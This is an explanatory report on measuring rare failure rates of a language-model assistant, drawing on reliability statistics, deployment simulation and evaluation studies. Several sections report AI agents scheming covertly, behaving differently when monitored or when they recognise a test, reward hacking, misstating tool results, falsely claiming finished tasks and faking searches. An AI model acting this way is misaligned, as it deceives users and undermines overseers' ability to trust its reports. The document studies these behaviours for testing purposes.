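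Testers also can't assume that wording will have the same effect in the next model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues that the performance of different prompt formats correlates only weakly between models. A format that brings out failures in one model may not do so in its replacement, so testers would have to screen for such effects again.

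### When almost every result is zero

Designed experiments can work well on prompts when the behavior is common. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 optional prompt components, such as a role for the model or an instruction to check its work. Each prompt used three components, which allowed 455 combinations, and the experiment tested 21 of them (4.6%). In each run, Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 200 mathematics problems, and the outcome was the percentage correct.

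The same 4,200 answers would be of little use for studying a rare failure. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the entire experiment would produce about four failures, and roughly 17 of the 21 runs would have none. At 1 in 100,000, there is a 96% chance that no run would have any. Logistic regression, the standard model for pass-or-fail data, works with the logarithm of the odds of failure, and its estimate goes to minus infinity for a level with no failures. Statistical corrections can keep the estimate finite, but if the whole experiment has no failures, the estimate depends mostly on the correction.

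Power calculations show how much data a tester would need. To compare two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, with 80% power and a 5% risk of announcing a difference that isn't there, the approximate number of trials in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, which covers errors in both directions, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power.

| Rates to tell apart | Trials in each group |
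|---|---|
| 10 in 100 and 20 in 100 | about 200 |
| 1 in 100 and 2 in 100 | about 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000 | about 23,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100,000 | about 2.35 million |

In a comparison of failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000, the two groups would contain about 24 and 47 failures. Those counts stay about the same however rare the failure is, so detecting a doubling takes enough trials to produce roughly 70 failures. At the headquarters' limit, that means 4.7 million requests, or nearly five years of the assistant's work. A factorial design can use those trials to study several factors at once. But if an interaction is measured as the difference between one factor's effects at the two levels of another, detecting one as large as a single factor's effect would take about four times as many trials.

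Studies of scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues a goal that its users don't want, show the problem in practice. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, varied features of the agent, such as its instructions and tools, and of its surroundings, such as the stakes and the level of oversight. The baseline rate of scheming was near zero in four realistic settings, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Instructions that the researchers designed to encourage agency and goal-seeking could produce high rates, but instructions taken from real products rarely did.

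Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found far more failures in *SchemeArena*. They gave five agents 400 scenarios and varied four factors: whether the agent had a long-term goal, whether it was under pressure, how strongly the prompt hinted at a strategy, and which parts of its work someone monitored. The levels of these factors allow 36 combinations, of which they used seven. Four of the seven form a complete factorial in goals and pressure. With neither a goal nor pressure, the scheming rate was 22% to 32%, depending on the model. Pressure alone added 2 to 8.5 percentage points, while a goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81%.

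These rates are high partly because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it during construction. Their automated judge may also have inflated the rates. Its published accuracy, precision and recall against human labels imply that it labeled every case as scheming, including the 17% that people had judged otherwise. The large effect of goals is probably real, at least in scenarios like these, but the 22% does not measure how often an agent would scheme in ordinary use.

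As the two studies illustrate, a tester who keeps the conditions realistic may have almost no failures to analyze. Stronger prompts or selected scenarios produce enough failures for an experiment, but the measured effects may not hold in the situations officers actually create.

### Measuring coverage of a model's inputs and its insides

Coverage measures have the simpler aim of showing how much of the possible variety a test included. NIST has published measures of the share of two-way, three-way or larger combinations of factor levels that appear in any set of tests, even one not designed as a covering array. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies the idea to machine learning by treating the dimensions of the input and output as factors. The tester must first divide any continuous quantity into a few discrete levels.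 That is reasonable for the brightness of an image, but with free text the tester has to invent the dimensions before dividing them.

A related measure is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes its use by Lanus and colleagues, who also found that a dataset with greater coverage led to a better-performing model. For the staff assistant, the tester could list the combinations in officers' real requests and calculate the share missing from the test. If real requests contained 600 pairs of settings and the test missed 60, the gap would be 10%, and the tester would know which 60 to add.

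Another approach measures coverage inside the model. A neural network is made up of many small computing units called neurons. The simplest measure is the share of neurons whose output passes a chosen threshold at least once during the test. The DeepXplore project introduced this measure, called neuron coverage, in 2017, by analogy with the share of code lines that a program's tests run. Researchers have since disagreed about whether high neuron coverage is strongly related to finding errors.

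In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a range of these criteria on language models. Inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, which suggests that the criteria responded to novelty and hardly at all to error. Using coverage to guide how new tests were created slightly raised the yield of error-causing inputs, by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction. The criteria were better at measuring the variety of a test set, behaving as intended in 26 of 33 configurations on one measure and 30 of 33 on another.

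By contrast, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports significant differences in coverage between normal queries and jailbreaks, and proposes using them to detect attacks and decide which tests to run first. The two findings are compatible, since a jailbreak is often strange text that would produce unusual activations in the network. A false claim about a supply record can follow an ordinary request, so there is less reason to expect neuron coverage to detect it. The tester also needs access to the model's activations, which the supplier of a closed model may not provide.

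Neither kind of coverage gives a failure rate. A combination counts as covered once it has appeared, regardless of how often it occurs in use or leads to a failure. A test could reach 100% on every measure and still provide very little evidence about whether the assistant makes a false claim in 1 in 1,000 requests or 1 in 100,000.

### What the methods do well

Designed experiments are most useful under conditions where failures are common, and such conditions may exist even in a system that rarely fails overall. Once the headquarters knows about time-outs, it might add an instruction telling the assistant to admit when it can't open a record. If the instruction cut the rate of false claims during time-outs from 5% to 2.5%, about 900 trials with it and 900 without it would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Finding that many time-outs by randomly sampling the assistant's ordinary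 requests would take millions of requests.

Experiments can also correct a tester's expectations. Ruan and colleagues found that telling agents their actions, but not their reasoning, were being monitored raised the scheming rate by about five percentage points in three closed models. With 400 independent scenarios in each setup, the random error on such a difference would be about three points, so the result for any one model is uncertain. The effect is worth a larger test because it appeared in all three models. Few people would have thought to try this condition if oversight had not been on the list of factors.

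A list of factors and levels is also a useful record of what a test covered. A later reader can see, for example, that the test included urgent requests and scanned documents but no conversations longer than ten turns. In *TEL'M*, a proposal for more rigorous testing, Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024) say that many published evaluations of language models lack even this. They found tests with too few samples, no error bounds, public questions that the model might have seen in training, and too little detail to repeat the work.

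TEL'M has five steps. The tester identifies the tasks of interest, the properties that matter in those tasks and a metric for each property, then designs the measurements, and finally carries them out and analyzes them. The discipline would improve most evaluations, but the sample-size formula that Cybenko and colleagues offer doesn't suit rare failures. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, under which an estimate has a 95% chance of falling within ε of the true rate if

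n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

Cybenko and colleagues give 738 samples for ε = 0.1, but the formula requires only 185; 738 is the number for ε = 0.05. For ε = 1 in 100,000, it requires about 18 billion. The inequality behind the formula has to hold for any failure rate, including 50%, where results vary most, so it requires far more samples than necessary when the rate is near zero. A zero-failure test of the same limit needs 299,572 trials. Cybenko and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated models could significantly reduce the number of samples they require.

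More helpfully, TEL'M defines every metric relative to a probability distribution of inputs, such as all the prompts that ChatGPT received in a given year. A factorial design instead gives each combination equal weight. The four combinations of urgency and time-outs average 1 false claim in 40 trials, while the assistant's rate in use is 1 in 100,000. To convert the first rate to the second, the headquarters would need to know how often each combination occurs among its officers' requests.

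## Which inputs does a measured failure rate describe?

A measured failure rate applies to a model on a particular mix of inputs. The mix that occurs in actual use is called the operational profile, a concept from software engineering. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, gave a procedure for determining this profile so that developers could divide their effort among functions according to use. Musa (1999) illustrates it with a call-handling system in which answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17% and fax calls 15%. A tester who draws test cases in these proportions measures the failure rate that the system's users will experience. Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, applied the same principle to a small model that classifies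 reviews as positive or negative.

A telephone system performs a limited number of operations, but officers can ask the staff assistant for anything they can put into words. Nobody can list the assistant's whole profile, so the tester has to sample requests from past use. The sample also has to preserve the conditions around each request, such as whether the record system was working.

### One model, several failure rates

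In the earlier example, the staff assistant makes a false claim in 1 in 20 requests sent while the record system is timing out. All its other requests together produce about 5 false claims in a million. If w is the share of requests sent during a time-out, then

failure rate = w × 0.05 + (1 − w) × 0.000005

| Share of requests during a time-out | Failure rate | False claims per million requests |
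|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 200,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 (the ordinary year) | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 18,000 | 55 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 2,000 | 505 |

The model is the same in all four rows. It meets the headquarters' limit in an ordinary year but exceeds it by a factor of fifty in a year when the record system is under strain.

A tester can use a result from one profile to bound the failure rate under another. If input x has share D(x) in the tested profile and D′(x) in the new one, and M is the largest value of D′(x)/D(x), then the failure rate under the new profile is at most M times the old one. For example, if time-outs become 100 times as common and no other kind of request grows by a larger factor, a bound of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 1,000. If the new profile contains requests that never occurred in the old one, M is infinite and the test gives no bound.

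Changing the mix of inputs affects some models' failure rates much more than others'. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on two sets of reading questions in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. GPT-4o answered 91% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but only 55% of the multiple-choice ones. Its failure rate would be about 13% if a tenth of the questions were multiple-choice and 41% if nine-tenths were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change would raise its failure rate only from 11% to 15%. These are failures of ability rather than disposition. The 55% is also doubtful, because the article elsewhere ranks GPT-4o above Claude Haiku 3.5 on the multiple-choice set, where Haiku's listed score is 86%. But the same arithmetic applies to any two contexts in which a model fails at different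 rates.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer that already serves millions of users has a large sample of their requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such a sample to forecast a model's failure rates before releasing it, a method called deployment simulation.

Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix), and the new model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of failure, and the share that fails is the forecast of the new model's failure rate after release. An automated audit also searches the replies for kinds of failure not yet listed. After the release, the same grader labels real conversations with the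 new model, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecast.

Simulating one reply leaves out how a user would have reacted to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4's use. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts covered 20 categories, of which 11 concerned content such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the others were dispositional failures in dealing with the user. One of these, misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result, is very like the staff assistant's failure. By the graders' count, GPT-5.4 did this in 207 of every 100,000 replies, or about 1 in 480, which is some 200 times the rate the headquarters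 would tolerate.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and froze a revised set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes in their comparison figures. Both corrections made the method look less impressive, which is some reassurance about how they handled the data.

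### How the forecasts turned out

The results for five of the behaviors show how uneven the forecasts were.

| Behavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
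| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicated was not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation predicted the rate of false statements about tools to within 4%, whereas assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have underestimated it by a factor of three. In the last two rows, however, GPT-5.2's rate was the better guess.

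The simulation was good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had caused failures before. Among the 13 cases of disallowed content in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the usual test in 7 (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism, where its prompts had produced no failures in any model and so could not indicate a direction. Excluding those three cases narrows the gap to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

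Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of a behavior and a model release. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because the actual rates range from a few cases per 100,000 replies to more than 300, and any forecast that separates common behaviors from rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.87 for the simulation, and nearly the same for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

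The study's main test was whether the simulation would beat that simple assumption. For each behavior, the score was

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of failures among N real replies. A lower score means that the outcome was less surprising under the forecast. Averaged over all 20 behaviors, the simulation scored slightly worse than the old rates (p = 0.66, so the data gave no support to the claim that it was better). The average depended heavily on a few common behaviors. The gain on tool results almost exactly canceled the loss on statements that the model's own reasoning had contradicted, and the calculator forecast then tipped the balance.

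The simulation came closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. That makes it most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one. Unfortunately, a tester can't know in advance which behaviors those will be. (How far a tester may rely on an earlier model's rate is a separate question.)

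### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

The calculator behavior, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had carried out a search. This was the only significant new kind of misbehavior that Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They found it when they ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so the audit would have given a warning at the time. This is encouraging, but it is one success with a fairly common behavior that the team already knew about.

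For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This let them split each error into two parts:

forecast / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes / rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes / real rate)

The first ratio, the prefix error, compares two simulations of the same model and measures how far off the forecast was because people used GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2. The second, the environment error, has the same model and kind of conversation on both sides, so any difference beyond chance must come from the simulation itself. The two errors can also cancel, making the forecast right by luck, as would happen if the old prefixes doubled a rate and the simulated environment halved it.

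The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replies were generated with different software from the software that serves users, a problem they have since corrected. If they are right, the next set of forecasts should have far fewer large errors.

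Tools are a harder problem because the staff assistant's false claims depend on whether the record system responds. Replaying its requests with a record system that always works would hide the failures that matter most, and connecting an untested model to the live system would be risky. Williams and colleagues handled a similar problem, with about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, by using another language model to simulate the tools. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

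The original conversation is particularly useful because it lets the simulator reproduce temporary faults, and unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior, according to the study. A judge model compared real and simulated endings of the same task. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Passing that comparison doesn't guarantee accurate failure rates, but when the team replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks, the rates were close to the real ones.

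### What the replayed conversations leave out

Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, Enterprise chats, requests that other companies' software sends directly to the model, and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore describe only the remaining conversations. Requests from a headquarters whose officers attach supply records would resemble the excluded traffic more than the included traffic.

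Rarity sets another limit. Before looking for new kinds of failure in GPT-5.4's real conversations, the team calculated how common one would have to be for their audit to find it. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most 10 new kinds to find. To keep the total risk of missing one at 5%, they allowed a 0.5% risk for each:

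Pr(fewer than 10 cases in N conversations) ≤ 0.05/10

This requires an expected count of about 20. With 700,000 conversations, the threshold is roughly 0.003% (1 in 35,000), and the audit found no new failures above it. A new failure at the headquarters' limit of 1 in 100,000 would be expected 7 times in that sample, with an 83% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. Lowering the threshold to 1 in 100,000 would take about 2 million conversations, or two years of the staff assistant's requests.

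The requirement is lower when the tester already has a grader for the failure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 but says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Outside testers have no access to private logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the graders couldn't read the model's private reasoning, as outsiders usually can't, the error on behaviors such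 as deception rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could have been due to chance.

A factor of 2.44 is surprisingly small for conversations that are two or three years old and began with much weaker models. Public data can therefore give an outsider a rough idea of how often a chatbot misbehaves. Few members of the public ask about ammunition certificates, so these data are less likely to help with the staff assistant.

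Even private logs go out of date. The rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions during that time, rather than from users' habits. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long period to get a broad sample, but their later analysis suggested that the most recent conversations may have been better.

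### When the model recognizes a test

A test can contain exactly the right mix of subjects and still differ from real use if the model can tell that it is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. Let a be the share of test trials that the model recognizes, r₁ its failure rate on those trials and r₀ its failure rate on the rest. The test then measures

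a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Suppose the staff assistant makes a false claim in 1 request out of 1,000, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 99.9% of the test requests, the measured rate is 1 in a million. It would pass the zero-failure test of 299,572 requests about 74% of the time, even though its rate in use is 100 times the limit. Running ten times as many trials would give the headquarters a more precise estimate of the failure rate under test, but would not remove the bias. Testing can also overstate the rate in use, for example if a model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game and misbehaves more than it otherwise would.

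Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways, using real conversations from December 2025 and January 2026. In the first, which comes from a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test. In the second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test. In the third, a monitor searched for any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing the model.

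| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Ordinary coding and mathematics tests were just as easy to identify, at 98.9% or more, but never led the model to mention an alignment test.

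The first measure shows only that tests contain recognizable clues, such as exam-style questions, not that the model noticed them while working or behaved differently as a result. The second measure is closer to what a tester needs to know, but it misses recognition that the model doesn't put into words. The 26.8% also comes almost entirely from one set of about 6,000 trials, in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation. The figure was 44% in those trials and zero in several other scheming tests. The size of this bias in a particular test therefore depends a great deal on how its designers wrote it.

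Deployment simulation appears to avoid most of the problem. One gap in the evidence is that GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model tested before release continues an older model's conversations. The new model might detect that the earlier replies differ from its own. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 suggest that this matters little, at least for recognition that the model states in its reasoning. GPT-5.4's reasoning mentioned a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies to GPT-5.2's prefixes and in 2.2 of every 100,000 in real use.

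### Carrying uncertainty about the profile into the estimate

Even with a good sample of past requests, a tester can't be sure how often each kind will occur next year. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a statistical model that makes the profile an explicit part of a reliability estimate. It divides a language model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into narrower subdomains. The overall success rate is

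Σ Wᵢ Σ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ

where θᵢⱼ is the success rate in subdomain j of domain i, Ωᵢⱼ is that subdomain's share of the domain's tasks, and Wᵢ is the domain's share of all tasks. Raising the result to the power n gives the chance of n successes in a row. An assistant exactly at the headquarters' limit, for instance, would get through an average day's 2,740 requests without a false claim about 97% of the time.

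The method is Bayesian, so the tester starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each success rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. Subdomains in the same domain share a prior, so results on Python problems also shift the estimate for data-science problems. Results in one domain don't affect the estimates for another. Since experts rarely agree on one prior, the tester enters a range of them and gets a range of estimates, an approach called imprecise probability.

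The range is a useful warning when failures are rare. Suppose one officer expects the staff assistant to fail in 1 request out of 1,000 and another expects 1 in 100,000, and each holds that view as firmly as if it rested on 1,000 earlier trials. After 500 clean prompts, the first officer's estimate becomes 1 in 1,500 and the second's becomes 1 in 150,000. The estimates still differ by a factor of 100, so the test has not helped settle the disagreement.

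The shares Ω and W can be fixed numbers or probability distributions, and a distribution would carry uncertainty about the profile through to the final estimate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat the shares as fixed in their theorems and describe their own handling of uncertain profiles as simplified. In most of their experiments, the shares follow the sizes of the benchmark datasets. They also tested several statistical methods in a simulation with a known true answer. Giving the simplest method the true shares instead of the dataset sizes reduced its error from about 0.013 to 0.008 with 1,900 trials, but slightly increased the error with ten times as many. So it is hard to tell from this simulation how much a tester gains by knowing the profile.

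For the staff assistant, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. If the headquarters thinks that next year has a 90% chance of being ordinary and a 10% chance of bringing a crisis in which 1 request in 100 meets a time-out, the expected failure rate is

0.9 × 1 in 100,000 + 0.1 × 1 in 2,000 ≈ 6 in 100,000

Neither kind of year would have that rate, so a planner would do better to report both figures, about 10 false claims in an ordinary year and about 500 in a crisis year, along with the chance of each.

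### A crisis and a new use

Peacetime logs may poorly represent the inputs a model would receive in a crisis. More officers would query the record system at once, so it would time out more often, and their requests would probably be shorter and more urgent. Some requests, such as an order to move a whole unit's supplies overnight, might not appear in the logs.

An assistant can pass a long test on peacetime requests and still fail much more often in a crisis. Suppose the assistant makes false claims only during time-outs, in 1 out of every 20 requests that involve one, and that only 1 peacetime request in 100,000 involves a time-out. It would pass the test of 299,572 requests with no failures about 86% of the time. If a crisis then raised the share of requests with time-outs to 1 in 100, the assistant would make a false claim in 1 request out of 2,000.

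The headquarters can reduce this risk by testing time-outs separately. If up to 1 request in 100 might involve a time-out, the assistant has to fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those requests to stay within the overall limit, even if it never fails on other requests. Testing for that rate takes 2,995 trials without a failure, each with a different request and a simulated time-out. Ordinary requests still need their own, much longer test. The headquarters should also track the share of requests with time-outs once the assistant is in use, because the result no longer applies if that share rises above 1 in 100.

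This works only for conditions someone has thought of. Records from military exercises could suggest others, although officers may write differently when they know that nothing depends on the answer.

A new use has no logs to replay. If officers start asking the assistant to draft evacuation plans, testers can invent requests or ask officers to write some, but any bound will apply only to those invented requests. Williams and colleagues likewise caution that their results aren't evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities. The headquarters could instead begin with a small group of officers, whose requests would be its first real sample of the new use, and have a clerk check every reply against the record system's log. About 3,000 checked requests without a false claim would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of false claims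 for that group's requests.

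## What counts as one trial in a conversation or an agent's task?

A clerk who checks 3,000 requests from a pilot group of officers has 3,000 trials only if the requests are independent. Officers often send several requests in one conversation, and each reply depends partly on the earlier ones, so a false claim in the third reply could easily lead to another in the fourth. If the 3,000 requests came from 150 conversations of 20 requests each, the headquarters might have anywhere from 150 to 3,000 trials' worth of evidence.

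The headquarters set its limit per request, but it could also have counted something smaller or larger.

| Unit | What one trial contains | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Response | One reply, sampled for a fixed input | Did a new instruction make false claims less likely on this request? |
| Turn | One message from an officer and the reply | How many replies should clerks double-check? |
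| Tool call | One action in another program, such as a lookup | Which actions should need a person's approval? |
| Episode | A whole conversation or agent task | Can the assistant do this kind of task unsupervised? |
| Hour of operation | Everything an agent does in an hour | How many people should be on watch? |
| Whole deployment | Every copy of the assistant, for as long as it is in use | Should the headquarters use it at all? |

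Williams and colleagues counted turns in their forecasts for ChatGPT, so a long conversation was more likely to be sampled than a short one. Counting turns measures how often a user receives a false statement, but it doesn't show how many conversations contain one. If GPT-5.4 misstated tool results in 207 of every 100,000 turns, the share of ten-turn conversations affected could be from 0.2% to 2.1%.

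If an agent may retry a task, one trial should include all its attempts. Programmers often count a coding problem as solved if any of k attempts passes the tests, a measure called pass@k. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that pass@k doesn't suit agents that operate other software, because every attempt changes the state of that software. For example, if the staff assistant orders the wrong parts on its first attempt and the right ones on its second, pass@k counts the task as solved even though the first order is still in place.

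### Failures per demand and per hour

Engineers who design automatic safety systems face a similar choice. These systems respond to demands, which are events such as a dangerous rise in pressure. According to the Norwegian university NTNU and research institute SINTEF, IEC 61511, a standard for such systems in process plants, recommends the average probability of failure on demand for systems that seldom meet a demand and the average probability of failure per hour for those that work continuously. It permits either measure for systems that meet demands often.

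In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand explain why engineers measure reliability differently for systems that are seldom needed and systems that must respond all the time. A safety valve that is seldom needed can be stuck for months without doing any harm, so engineers want to know how likely it is to be stuck when the pressure rises. If a system must respond all the time, any failure may cause an accident directly, so engineers want to know how often it fails.

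The staff assistant mostly answers requests, so a failure rate per demand suits it. It handles about 114 requests an hour, and at the headquarters' limit it would make a false claim about once in five weeks. An hourly rate would suit an agent that watches stock levels all night and orders parts without anyone asking. But hourly rates are a poor way to compare two models, because a model that works twice as fast with the same chance of failure per action has twice the hourly failure rate.

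Many reliability calculations for language models assume that each task is unaffected by earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks in fresh sessions with no memory of previous tasks. They say a fundamentally different model is needed when outcomes depend on each other through memory or tools. They also note that, for software with a memory, an "input" may mean the whole sequence of inputs since the last reset. For the assistant, that sequence is an episode.

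### What a correlated turn is worth

Suppose that a test has k episodes of m turns each, and that each turn fails with probability r. If a failed turn counts as 1 and any other as 0, the variance of one turn's result is v = r(1 − r). Let ρ be the correlation between any two turns in the same episode. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always pass or fail together. The number of failures in one episode then has variance

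m·v + m(m − 1)·ρ·v

because the episode has m turns and m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different turns. If the episodes are independent, their variances add up. Dividing the total by (km)² gives the variance of the measured failure rate:

(v / km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first part is the variance that km independent turns would give. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation increases the variance.

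With 500 episodes of 20 turns and a correlation of 0.3 between turns in the same episode, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 10,000 turns carry as much information as about 1,490 independent ones. Doubling the length of every episode would raise this to only about 1,570, while doubling the number of episodes would raise it to about 2,990. The upper limit for 500 episodes of any length is 500/0.3, or about 1,670 independent turns.

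The same reasoning applies to an agent that attempts each task several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the variance of the average success rate over M tasks is

(τ² + s²) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and s² is the average sampling variance within a task. More attempts at the same tasks reduce s² but leave τ² unchanged. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. That works out to a correlation of about 0.3 between two attempts at the same task.

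Rare failures can be much less correlated and still inflate the variance substantially in long episodes. Suppose that 1 episode in 10,000 takes place entirely during a time-out and has false claims in 1 turn out of 20, while turns in all other episodes fail at a rate of 1 in 200,000. The overall rate is the headquarters' limit of 1 in 100,000, and the correlation is only 0.025, but the design effect for episodes of 200 turns is still about 6.

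### Measuring the dependence

A test that produces plenty of failures also shows how strongly they cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced clustered standard errors to language-model testing from the social sciences. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. Miller's version starts from the ordinary one and adds a term for related results:

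SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of results, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different results within the same group. If results in a group tend to rise and fall together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

Clustered standard errors can be much larger than ordinary ones. MGSM, one of the benchmarks in Miller's article, has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its ordinary standard error was 0.86 percentage points and its clustered one was 1.62, so the 2,500 questions provided about as much information as 700 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The software library *evalci* (2026) makes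 these calculations easier to apply to a table of test results.

Sometimes a group larger than the episode matters. D'Oro and colleagues test agents on phone applications in which the task, the stored data and the appearance of the screen all vary. They calculate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test results and records how much the average changes. In their simulation, 95% intervals contained the true value only 17% of the time when the bootstrap resampled just the repeated runs. Resampling the data and screen settings as well raised this to 56%, and adding the tasks raised it to 95%. The differences were this large partly because about two-thirds of the real configurations behind the simulation had never succeeded and the rest always had, so repeating a run added almost no information.

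*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, instead fits a hierarchical model, which estimates a success rate for each group and assumes that these rates vary around a shared average. The estimate for a group with little data moves toward that average, an effect called partial pooling. For example, if the staff assistant completed ten supply tasks and 500 personnel tasks, the personnel results would help steady the estimate for supply.

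Luettgau and colleagues object that Miller's approach needs about 20 to 30 results per group, which is often too many for agents because one task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. A later paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, supports them. It compared two estimates of the effect of extra reasoning on an agent benchmark. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimate changed a quarter as much as the estimate from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups.

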